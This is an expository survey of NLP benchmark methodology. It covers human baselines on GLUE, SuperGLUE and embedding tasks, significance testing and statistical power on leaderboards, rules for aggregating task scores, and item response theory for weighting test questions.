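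A model that can recognise unanswerable questions must also take into account the penalty for a wrong answer. In SQuAD 2.0 systems, the tuned threshold reflected this penalty, but for a language model the information can only come from its instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests models with prompts that state the scoring rule, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is greater than t. Earlier researchers had tried this on four leading models. The models abstained more often as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9 they still scored below a system that always abstains.

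The new experiments on open models suggest that such increases can be misleading. Telling the models that they could reply "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% when t was 0.75, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed it by less than one percentage point. Abstention depended on the wording of the instruction and hardly at all on the stated value of t, so abstention rates alone can't show whether a model takes the risk of being wrong into account.

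## Human scores on GLUE, SuperGLUE and sentence similarity

Readers of the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard could see when systems passed the human score of 89.5. GLUE launched without a human score for its nine tasks. In May 2019, when the best system scored 83.9 on GLUE, Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on the tasks to find out how much room for improvement was left.

### Crowdworkers on GLUE

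The annotators were non-experts hired through Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read short instructions and labelled 20 examples from the development set, with a button that revealed the official answers. Workers who got fewer than 65% right couldn't continue, but this filter was weak because they could change their answers after seeing the official ones. Those who passed labelled a random sample of 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI), for an average of $17 an hour.

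Five people labelled each item, and the majority label became the human answer, except on STS-B, where it was the average of the five ratings. Some instructions restated the task in everyday terms. For example, in the grammar task, CoLA, workers judged whether a native speaker of English had said the sentence.

For tasks with two metrics, the table gives their average. BigBird, a BERT variant trained on several tasks together, was the best system at the time. The last two columns cover only the items on which all five workers agreed.

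| Task | People | BigBird | People, unanimous items | BERT-large, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 89.7 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 89.3 | 96.8 | 89.1 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.7 | 98.9 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
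| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| Average | 87.1 | 83.9 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

People led on six of the nine tasks, but their higher average came entirely from WNLI, where BigBird only matched the score for always answering "not entailment". Without WNLI, people would average 85.9 and BigBird 86.2. Progress on WNLI was therefore likely to put a system above the human average. Synced (2019) reported in June that a Microsoft ensemble had reached 87.6, with a much better score on WNLI. By early July the best average was 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE*, and the best accuracy on WNLI had risen to 90.4% because researchers had found a way to generate extra training examples.

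Nangia and Bowman reasonably call their figure conservative. In an earlier test of CoLA, linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 by majority vote, 4.9 points higher than Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers.

### Why models beat people on Quora questions

People fell furthest behind on QQP, the task with pairs of Quora questions. They got 80.4% right, with an F1 of 59.5, while BERT-large got 89.3% right, with an F1 of 72.1.

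The official Quora labels follow conventions that are hard to state as a short rule. For example, "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" are labelled equivalent, but "Which European countries provide mostly free university education to Indian citizen?" and "What countries provide free education to Indian students?" are not. Both labels are defensible. Nangia and Bowman didn't have the material that Quora's labellers had worked from, and they couldn't infer simple instructions from the data.

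Nangia and Bowman's workers had 20 examples to learn the conventions from, while the models had 364,000. To see how much this mattered, they fine-tuned BERT on smaller samples. With 5,000 examples, BERT still scored slightly higher than people (82.2% accuracy and an F1 of 61.0), but with 1,000 it scored lower (77.8% and 55.8). BERT's lead on QQP therefore depends on having seen thousands of Quora's labels, and is poor evidence that BERT is better than people at recognising when two questions mean the same thing.

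### Items on which all five workers agreed

Restricting the test to unanimous items raised the human score from 87.1 to 93.7. The restriction removes both items that the instructions didn't settle and items that are hard for anyone. Nangia and Bowman used BERT to separate the two effects. BERT had learned the labels from data, so vague instructions couldn't hurt it, and it should gain only from the removal of hard items. Its average rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. BERT's accuracy lead over people shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1 on QQP, and people overtook it on MRPC, the other paraphrase task. Both changes fit the view that unclear guidelines had held people back.

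Part of the human gain, however, comes from the filtering method. Filtering by the workers' own answers keeps the items that they found easy, and nobody filtered by BERT's answers. The gap between people and BERT widened from 6.6 points to 10.2, but some of that would have happened even with perfect instructions. People who knew the labelling conventions well would probably score between 87 and 94.

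### SuperGLUE

Because models had so little room left to improve on GLUE, its creators and several colleagues built a successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019. They asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task had to be beyond current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, without specialist knowledge. It also needed public training data, a simple format and an automatic score that matched human judgement. They tested BERT and people on the proposals that met these conditions, then dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training.

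Eight tasks remained. RTE came from GLUE, as did the Winograd sentences behind WNLI, which were reworked. The scores below are again averages of paired metrics. BERT++ is BERT-large with extra training on related datasets for four of the tasks.

| Task | What the system decides | People | BERT++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause | 97.4 | 87.6 |
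| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third | 100.0 | 73.8 |
| MultiRC | Which candidate answers to a question about a paragraph are true | 66.9 | 47.1 |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills a gap in a sentence | 91.5 | 71.7 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 93.6 | 79.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 80.0 | 69.5 |
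| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 64.3 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 71.5 |

One WiC example uses "board" in different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". The human scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD came from earlier studies. For the other four tasks, SuperGLUE followed Nangia and Bowman's procedure on Mechanical Turk, with up to 30 practice examples and a majority vote of five workers.

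The 18-point gap comes partly from how *SuperGLUE* chose its tasks. It left out PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, because BERT got 91.9% right and the human workers 84%. It also dropped a task on spotting insincere Quora questions, where BERT led by 67.2 to 66.7. *SuperGLUE* acknowledges that such human scores depend on the clarity of the instructions and the workers' effort, so a task could have missed the final list because its instructions were poor. The benchmark's starting gap is therefore better evidence of which tasks were hard for BERT than of people's general lead in understanding English.

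Systems matched the human score on SuperGLUE in under two years. According to Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and an ensemble of Microsoft's DeBERTa models scored 90.3 a day later. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, which is 0.1 above the human score. One more correct answer among WSC's 146 test items would raise the average by almost as much, about 0.09 (100/146/8). Microsoft wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

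*Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022) describes the system that led the SuperGLUE leaderboard in October 2022 with 91.3, only one point more than DeBERTa's ensemble had scored 21 months earlier. By then SuperGLUE was saturated, as GLUE had been before it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

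### Whether the high scores are superhuman

By 2023 people ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard, 8th on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined what such rankings compare. On five of SuperGLUE's eight scored tasks, all except COPA, WiC and WSC, at least one of the five leading systems beat people.

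One objection is that people labelled only a sample of the test items that systems labelled. They labelled 100 of the 3,245 items in BoolQ, 500 of 3,000 in RTE and 300 of 1,400 in WiC. The samples were random, so they favour neither side, but they add a lot of noise. A human score of 89 on 100 items is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 81 to 94, which includes the best system's 92.4 on BoolQ.

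Most human scores are for majority votes, but the 80.0 on WiC is an average of individual scores. If five people each get 80% right and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same items wrong, so the actual gain would be smaller, but a vote might well have widened the human lead on WiC over the best system, which scored 77.7.

Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's designers measured themselves, and was not reported for MultiRC. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay made people careless, which could help explain why systems outscore humans by several points on ReCoRD and MultiRC. This is plausible but untested, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. The workers who scored 100 on COPA had both higher pay and an easier task.

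Some of the labels are wrong. A BoolQ passage calls shower gel an "effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. In MultiRC, "Mass of the object" counts as a correct answer to one question and "The object's mass" as a wrong answer to the same question. Such errors lower human scores, while a system may learn any pattern behind them. In CB, for instance, a phrase like "I don't think" before a statement usually goes with the label "false", although strictly a speaker who doesn't think something is true may still leave the matter open.

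At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six WiC items, and on three of them most people disagreed with the official label. Eighteen saw the same sense of "picture" in "The author gives a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "He had no clear picture of himself or his world", but the official label is that the senses differ. Tedeschi and colleagues looked for doubtful items and didn't estimate how common they are, so their examples show that the human scores are too low, but not by how much. Some of the errors will have lowered systems' scores as well.

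They conclude that nobody has good evidence for superhuman language ability, but concede that the same flaws mean nobody can claim people are still better. They want benchmark builders to train and pay annotators properly, describe who the annotators were, and publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for evaluations of newer models and includes a reporting checklist.

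### What a weak human baseline is still good for

The best reply to this critique is to give up the word "superhuman". SuperGLUE's human scores were only meant to check that the benchmark had room above the best system. When DeBERTa passed them, Sam Bowman, who worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, told VentureBeat there was no reason to believe SuperGLUE could detect further progress beyond "a small remaining margin". He made no claim about human ability, and his judgement only requires the human score to be near the level where label errors and ambiguous items obscure real differences between systems.

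The later scores mostly support his view. SuperGLUE's top score rose 18 points to match the human score, then one more point in almost two years. GLUE's top score rose nearly 4 points above the human score of 87.1, to the 90.8 that Microsoft reported in January 2021, so the human score was a somewhat early warning for GLUE. Its creators had already stopped recommending it as a measure of progress when the lead over people was 1.3 points.

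A weak human baseline can also mislead benchmark builders. If poor instructions lower people's scores, builders may discard a task that still separates good systems from better ones, which could have happened with PAWS. The slowdown is visible in the leaderboard without any human score, but people's answers can help explain it by showing whether the remaining errors lie in the systems or in the labels. That requires looking at the items on which people disagree, as Nangia and Bowman did, and not just at the average.

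### People on embedding tasks

Until recently, nobody had measured human performance this way on the tasks developers use to compare text embeddings. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues did so in *HUME* (2025), using 16 datasets from the embedding suite MTEB. Some datasets come in several languages, giving 26 combinations of task and language. The team tested people and 13 embedding models on the same items, which avoids the mismatch that Tedeschi and colleagues criticised.

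The samples contain only 20 to 50 items per combination. Two people annotated the English items, and one person annotated the items in each of the other languages. The annotators were co-authors of the study, all men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language processing, and they worked without seeing the official answers.

People averaged 77.6, and the best model, Jasper, averaged 80.1. Two other models also scored higher than people, and ten scored lower. The averages for each type of task are below, with the best model for each.

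| Kind of task | What people did | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Chose a label, such as positive or negative | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Clustering | Sorted texts into groups of their own making | 68.1 | 79.1 |
| Reranking | Judged which documents were relevant to a query | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| STS | Rated the similarity of two texts | 76.5 | 77.1 |

The overall STS scores are nearly tied, but there are large differences between datasets. Scores are Spearman correlations with the official ratings, multiplied by 100, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. SICK-R is the relatedness half of SICK.

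| Dataset | Language | People | Range | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | English | 91.2 | 85–95 | 92.0 |
| SICK-R | English | 82.7 | 69–91 | 94.1 |
| STS Benchmark | English | 80.4 | 68–88 | 90.9 |
| STS22 (news articles) | English | 78.4 | 59–89 | 82.9 |
| STS22 | Arabic | 67.6 | 42–83 | 40.9 |
| STS22 | Russian | 58.7 | 29–78 | 69.5 |

On the STS Benchmark, the two annotators scored 12 points lower than the crowdworkers Nangia and Bowman tested on the same dataset, who reached a Spearman correlation of 92.6. The number of raters probably explains most of the difference. The two annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.58. If a rating is a true value plus independent random error, as the earlier estimate of the STS ceiling assumed, the average of two such raters would correlate with the true values at about 0.86, and the average of five at about 0.93. Nangia and Bowman's workers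 had also practised on 20 examples with answers. The best embedding model beats two unpractised raters on this test but falls slightly short of five practised ones.

The clearest human leads were in languages other than English. People scored 95.0 on Arabic sentiment, compared with 77.5 for the best embedding model, and led by 27 points on Arabic news similarity. They also led on Russian and Norwegian sentiment, but by less than the margin of error. On English sentiment, from the same multilingual dataset, people scored 77.5 and the best model scored 95.5.

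El Assadi and colleagues attribute the human leads to cultural knowledge that current models lack. Their own data make this doubtful for sentiment, because GPT-5 mini, one of nine large language models given the same items, matched the human score on Arabic sentiment exactly. The weakness on sentiment seems to belong to the embedding models they tested, not to language models in general. On Arabic news similarity, the best language model scored 57.1, well below the human 67.6, but that comparison rests on one person and 30 pairs.

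### Faults that the annotators found

Some Russian news pairs are officially labeled as identical in meaning although one article includes figures or background that the other lacks. People lost points for rating these pairs as only partly similar. Some texts also contained page numbers, advertisements or lists of related news left over from web pages.

A dataset of emotions in short messages labels as joy a complaint about feeling "very cheated" by a partner who plays games all day. The two annotators agreed on 52% of its items and scored 45.8, while the best model scored 75.4. When the annotators sorted scientific papers by topic, their groupings agreed no better than chance, because many papers belong to several fields. The annotators scored 49.2 on this task, and the best model scored 84.6.

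El Assadi and colleagues conclude that models look superhuman mainly where people disagree, because the models reproduce consistent but arbitrary labels. This explanation is convincing for the emotion dataset, where the models have a small classifier that learns from labelled examples, as on QQP, and the people had no such examples. It doesn't fit reranking, where the annotators agreed well with each other and the best models still beat them by 7 to 14 points on all four English datasets. A low human score can come from a bad dataset or from tired or unpractised annotators.

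They recommend that benchmarks report human agreement beside the models' scores, and that builders repair or remove any dataset where the correlation between raters is below 0.6. The STS Benchmark is below this cut-off, at 0.58, though they list it among the reliable datasets. With 50 pairs and two raters, the true correlation could be from about 0.36 to 0.74, so applying a 0.6 cut-off would take more annotators than they had.

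## How the leaderboards turn scores into a ranking

Small samples make the rankings of systems uncertain, as they did the human scores. At the top of Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, for example, IE-Net leads FPNet by six questions, with an exact-match score of 90.939 to FPNet's 90.871.

The 8,862 test questions are only a sample of the questions that workers could have written. If a system's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

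√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.909 × 0.091 / 8,862 ) ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 points. IE-Net's lead is 0.07 points, less than a quarter of that.

Comparing the lead with the error of a single score isn't quite the right test, though, because both systems answered the same questions. A sample with many hard questions lowers both scores and may leave the lead unchanged. A paired test looks only at the questions on which one system was right and the other wrong. In McNemar's test, b is the number that only the first system got right and c is the number that only the second got right:

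χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If two systems are equally good, χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so researchers usually call a larger value significant. For IE-Net and FPNet, b − c is 6, so χ² exceeds 3.84 only if the two systems had different outcomes on fewer than ten of the 8,862 questions.

They almost certainly differed on far more questions. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, obtained figures from SQuAD's creators on how often leaderboard systems agree, and fitted a formula to 14 comparisons. The formula predicts that two systems with these scores will have different outcomes on about 2.8% of the questions, or roughly 250. That gives χ² = 36/250 ≈ 0.14, so two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large about 70% of the time. A significant lead would take about 31 questions, or 0.35 points, so IE-Net has no clear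 lead over roughly the next five entries either. The 250 is an estimate, but a six-question gap would not be significant at any plausible value.

McNemar's test needs answers that are either right or wrong, so it doesn't work for F1, which gives partial credit. A paired bootstrap works for F1. It draws 8,862 questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, keeps both systems' scores for each question together, and recomputes the gap between the systems. If the middle 95% of the gaps from thousands of such draws includes zero, the test set hasn't reliably shown which system is better.

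Stanford does not apply such a test to its table. Neighbouring entries share a rank when one leads on exact match and the other on F1, as SA-Net-V2 and Retro-Reader do in fifth place. An entry that leads on both ranks higher, however small the lead.

### Whether a test set is large enough

A significance test can also miss a real improvement. Its power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues give an example in which a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one and the two agree on 90% of the items, so the new model alone is right on 6% and the old one alone on 4%. With 500 test items, the expected counts are b = 30 and c = 20, which give χ² = 100/50 = 2, below the threshold, and the power is about 25%. With 2,000 items, the expected counts are 120 and 80, χ² is 8, and the power is nearly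 80%.

Low power also exaggerates the improvements that reach significance. With 500 items, a true 2-point gain is significant only when chance makes it look bigger, so the significant gains average 1.9 times the true gain. With 2,000 items, they average 1.1 times the true gain.

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power. They compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result or, for SQuAD 2.0, the average gain between successive leaderboard records.

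| Test set | Best accuracy | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 90.7 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

The first three test sets are too small to reliably detect gains of the size researchers usually report on them. The other rows look better than they should because the averages include early jumps such as BERT's, and later gains are smaller. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them.

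Most of the surveyed GLUE papers reported no significance test on the test set. An estimated 46% of the claimed improvements had adequate statistical power, and about 51% would have been significant. On the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, 17 of 143 submissions were significantly better on the test set than the best system before them.

All of this concerns single tasks. GLUE ranks models by their average score over several tasks, and Card and colleagues leave gains in such an average to future work. These tests also don't capture the variation between training runs of the same model, which was large for BERT on HANS.

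### Three means and two ways of voting

A benchmark with several tasks needs a rule for combining them. GLUE uses the plain arithmetic mean of its n task scores. Two other means punish low scores more:

geometric mean = (x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

F1 uses the harmonic mean. If all the scores are equal, the three means are equal too. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest.

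Voting rules treat each task as a voter and use only the order of the systems on it. In a Borda count with three systems, the best on a task gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. A Condorcet winner is a system that wins more tasks than it loses against each of the other systems.

The scores of three invented systems show how much can depend on the rule.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Borda points |
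|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99 | 82 | 60 | **80.3** | 78.7 | 77.0 | 3 |
| System B | 60 | 84 | 82 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 73.6 | **4** |
| System C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | **80.0** | **80.0** | 2 |

A wins on the plain average because it scores 99 on task 1. C wins on the other two means because it has no weak task. B wins the Borda count and is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats both A and C on tasks 2 and 3. In the pairwise comparison with A, B's 22-point lead on task 3 counts no more than its 2-point lead on task 2, and its 39-point deficit on task 1 counts as only one loss.

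A Borda count can also reorder two systems when someone submits an unrelated one. Suppose two weak newcomers enter, one scoring 75, 70 and 50 and the other 74, 71 and 51. With five systems, the points run from 4 down to 0, and A now has 9 points to B's 8. The newcomers beat B on task 1 but never beat A, so A overtakes B even though neither system's scores have changed. A plain average can't reorder existing systems this way, because each system's average depends only on its own scores.

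### Re-ranking GLUE and SuperGLUE

Three groups have applied such rules to the real leaderboards. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recomputed the May 2021 results with geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE, and they concluded that systems had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

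The change of mean isn't what moved them. SuperGLUE has eight scored tasks and two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out, and Shavrina and Malykh's new means include the diagnostic sets. Their published scores give these results for people and for DeBERTa, the top system:

| SuperGLUE | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Eight scored tasks, arithmetic mean | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight scored tasks, geometric mean | 89.1 | 89.9 |
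| Eight scored tasks, harmonic mean | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| With the diagnostic sets, arithmetic mean | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| With the diagnostic sets, geometric mean | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| With the diagnostic sets, harmonic mean | 88.0 | 86.9 |

Under every mean, DeBERTa leads when only the scored tasks count, and people lead when the diagnostic sets count too. The diagnostic sets arguably belong in the ranking because they test things that the main tasks miss, but that is a question of which tasks to use rather than which mean.

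The GLUE comparison is also uneven, because the published harmonic means can be reproduced only if DeBERTa's includes a diagnostic score of about 53 and the human one includes none. On the nine scored tasks alone, DeBERTa's harmonic mean is about 90.0 and the human one is 85.5. Shavrina and Malykh also re-ranked the systems on two multilingual benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE, and the order didn't change, because the scores were further apart.

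Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object to averaging scores because tasks use metrics on different scales. They would ideally use the Kemeny consensus, the order that disagrees with the separate task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Because this is very slow to compute when there are many systems, they approximate it with a Borda count.

Across 105 GLUE systems, the Borda order and the order by average had a Kendall's τ of 0.92, which means that about 4% of pairs of systems were in the opposite order. The top three stayed the same, but one system rose from 11th to eighth and ELECTRA from 12th to tenth. Kendall's τ was 0.91 for SuperGLUE and 0.82 for XTREME, where the third-best system by average came sixth in the Borda order.

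Colombo and colleagues also re-ranked the systems on random subsets of the tasks, and the Borda ranking changed less than the ranking by average score. This is an advantage if a benchmark's choice of tasks was arbitrary, a concern that also applies to embedding suites such as MTEB. Ranks had a larger advantage in their simulations, but some of these multiply one task's scores by a constant. That distortion can't happen on GLUE, where no task score exceeds 100.

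Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, tried eight voting rules. On GLUE, the system with the best average came first under every rule in their main comparison, and the geometric mean left the top seven in the same order. The human baseline rose 13 places, to second, under the plurality and Dowdall rules. Plurality counts only first places, while the Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The human baseline has the best score on a few tasks, such as RTE, but poor scores on others, such as QQP. These two rules give little or no weight to the poor scores.

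On SuperGLUE, humans ranked first under the plurality rule, the Dowdall rule and Copeland's rule, which scores each system by its one-against-one victories minus its defeats. The Borda count ranked the top four on GLUE and the top six on SuperGLUE in the same order as the average score did.

Rofin and colleagues report a τ of 0.41 between Borda and the average on GLUE, far below Colombo and colleagues' 0.92. Rofin and colleagues used fewer systems, but their figure is still hard to believe because they also report that the two rules agree on which seven systems are at the top and which seven are at the bottom. For τ to be 0.41, the rules would have to put most pairs of the systems in between in opposite orders.

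For each GLUE system, they checked whether any weighting of the tasks could make it the Condorcet winner. This was possible for nine systems and impossible for 88. On SuperGLUE, the T5 model wins if two question-answering tasks, BoolQ and MultiRC, get half the weight each. The choice of rule can therefore change which of a few leading systems comes first, but it rarely makes a mediocre system the winner.

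### The case for the plain average

SuperGLUE keeps the plain average for lack of a fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently. The average is easy to check with a calculator, and it preserves the size of differences, so a 10-point gain on RTE counts ten times as much as a 1-point gain. For tasks scored by accuracy, it is the chance that the system gets a random item from a randomly chosen task right.

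The harmonic mean has no such meaning. Shavrina and Malykh recommend it because accuracies are rates, but it is the right average only for some rates. Someone who drives to a town at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h averages 48 km/h, the harmonic mean, because the slow leg takes longer. Nothing in a benchmark corresponds to that extra time. The harmonic mean gives more weight to tasks with low scores. At DeBERTa's scores on GLUE, one more point on CoLA (71.5) raises the mean almost twice as much as one more point on QNLI (99.2). This weighting is hard to defend, because CoLA's scores are low partly because of its metric, the Matthews correlation.

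Ranking systems on each task removes the problem of scale, but it can also give different places to systems whose scores differ only by noise. Five of the leading systems on GLUE scored between 97.0 and 97.5 on SST-2, a range half as wide as the smallest gain that the test set can reliably detect. A Borda count gives their order on SST-2 as much weight as their order on QQP, where 391,000 test examples make small differences meaningful.

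Voting rules also make the ranking less stable. Rofin and colleagues started with two random GLUE systems and added the others one at a time. On average, the order of the first two changed about eight times under Borda, three times under Copeland's rule and never under the plain average. Plurality left 25 of the 30 systems tied with another. Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, shows that no rule that uses only rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that new entrants don't affect the order of the existing ones. The plain average meets this condition because it uses the scores themselves.

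The average's main weakness is that it mixes different metrics. The best remedy is probably to publish the task scores beside it, as GLUE does, so that readers can see whether a system leads on every task or ranks high because of one.

### Questions that separate systems

Within a task, an average gives every question the same weight. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) points out that a question which every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, reveals nothing about which system is better. Item response theory, which testing organisations use to score exams such as the SAT, estimates how much each question does reveal. A common version gives each system a skill θ, and each question a difficulty β and a discrimination γ:

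P(correct) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)) )

When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A large discrimination γ makes the chance rise steeply around that point. Suppose two systems have skills of 0.9 and 1.1. On a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 3, their chances are 43% and 57%. On an easy question with difficulty −3 and discrimination 1, they are 98.0% and 98.4%. A few questions like the first would distinguish the two systems better than hundreds like the second.

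A computer estimates these numbers together from a table of which system got which question right. If every question had the same discrimination, ranking the systems by θ would give the same order as counting their correct answers. When discrimination varies, two systems with equal accuracy can have different skills, and the one that did better on the more discriminating questions ranks higher.

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied this to the SQuAD leaderboard in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021). Rodriguez's dissertation, *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering* (2021), includes the study and reports that the model accurately predicted which questions a system would get right. Weighting the questions this way also made the leaderboard more reliable at telling better systems from worse ones, including in the "cold start" case, where a new system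 has few scored answers.

The method can also find faulty questions. If strong systems miss a question more often than weak ones do, its discrimination is negative, and a likely reason is that the official answer is wrong. This would be useful for SQuAD 2.0, where perhaps 300 test questions labelled unanswerable do have an answer. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that most earlier work of this kind in language processing used people's answers instead of models'. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses the theory to rank language models with fewer test items.

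Item response theory has drawbacks that the plain average doesn't. It needs every system's answer to every question, and it ranks systems using weights that few readers could check. Its estimates also depend on which systems are included. If the strongest ones use the same shortcut, the questions that reward it will seem to separate strong systems from weak ones especially well and get more weight. The method can therefore make a ranking more precise without establishing what the ranking measures.

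### Fifty-three encoders on GLUE

In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) ran an unusually large test of whether GLUE scores can distinguish good ways of training a sentence encoder from mediocre ones. They trained 53 encoders in different ways and built a model on each encoder for each of the nine GLUE tasks, 477 models in all.

In the first set of experiments, the encoder was a recurrent network that took pretrained ELMo word vectors as input. The researchers trained it on one or more tasks, froze it, and trained a new network on top for each GLUE task. As a baseline, they used a frozen encoder with random weights. The table shows some of the development-set results. The STS-B score is the average of its two correlations.

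| What the encoder trained on | GLUE average | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 68.2 | 16.9 | 82.2 |
| Replies on Reddit | 66.9 | 15.3 | 81.7 |
| English–Russian translation | 68.4 | 16.8 | 83.0 |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 69.1 | 16.7 | 82.2 |
| Predicting the next word | 70.4 | 30.7 | 81.1 |
| All tasks together | 70.4 | 33.2 | 79.9 |

The best encoders score 2.2 points above the random one. Of the 16 encoders trained on a single task, 13 finished within one point of the random encoder. When Wang and colleagues repeated the random-encoder experiment five times with different seeds, the GLUE average had a standard deviation of 0.4. Two runs of the same set-up would differ by more than a point about one time in thirteen, so most of the order among these 13 could easily change on a second run.

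The random encoder is a stronger baseline than it sounds because the network on top also received ELMo's word vectors through a connection that bypassed the encoder, and on several tasks it could compare the two sentences word by word. Much of the GLUE score in this set-up therefore came from the word vectors and the task-specific training. The narrow range of scores shows only that the benchmark could barely distinguish the encoders, not that they had learned equally little.

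The encoder trained on next-word prediction stands out mostly on one task, CoLA, where it scored 13.8 points more than the random encoder. Because the overall score is an average over nine tasks, CoLA accounts for 1.5 points of its 2.2-point lead. On STS-B, it scored slightly lower than the random encoder, so someone who wanted vectors for comparing sentences would have little reason to prefer it, even though it is at the top of this table.

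Across about 20 encoders, CoLA scores correlated at 0.86 with the GLUE average, while STS-B scores correlated at −0.36 with the average and −0.60 with CoLA. With so few encoders, −0.36 could be chance, but −0.60 probably isn't. Wang and colleagues attribute the negative figure for STS-B to the task gaining nothing from next-word prediction.

GLUE limits submissions to its test set, so only the two best encoders, which had tied at 70.4 on the development set, were submitted. On the test set, the one trained on all tasks scored 68.5 and the one trained on next-word prediction scored 66.5. That 2-point gap is almost as large as the whole range on the development set, from the encoder with random weights to the best one.

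Without any extra training task, a fine-tuned BERT averaged 78.8 on GLUE, more than 8 points above all of these encoders. Training BERT on MNLI first raised the average to 79.6, but this gain of 0.8 could be noise, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.5. Training it first on English–German translation lowered the average to 73.9, a drop clearly too large to be noise. GLUE scores were enough to identify a major advance and a harmful training step, but not to rank a dozen similar methods.

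### What a ranking by score leaves out

Even a precise ranking may not suit the people who use it. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applies the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product, to leaderboards. A model's utility to its user rises with accuracy and falls with size, energy use and response time, but most leaderboards rank only by accuracy or a similar score.

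A ranking also rewards an improvement only if it moves a system up. Suppose simple word statistics reach 78% on a task, a recurrent network 81% and a large BERT-based model 92%. A small, fast model with 85% would be useful to many people, but its developers would gain little from submitting it because it would be nowhere near the top. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky see the same problem with fairness and with robustness to unfamiliar text, which don't raise a system's rank unless the test set covers them.

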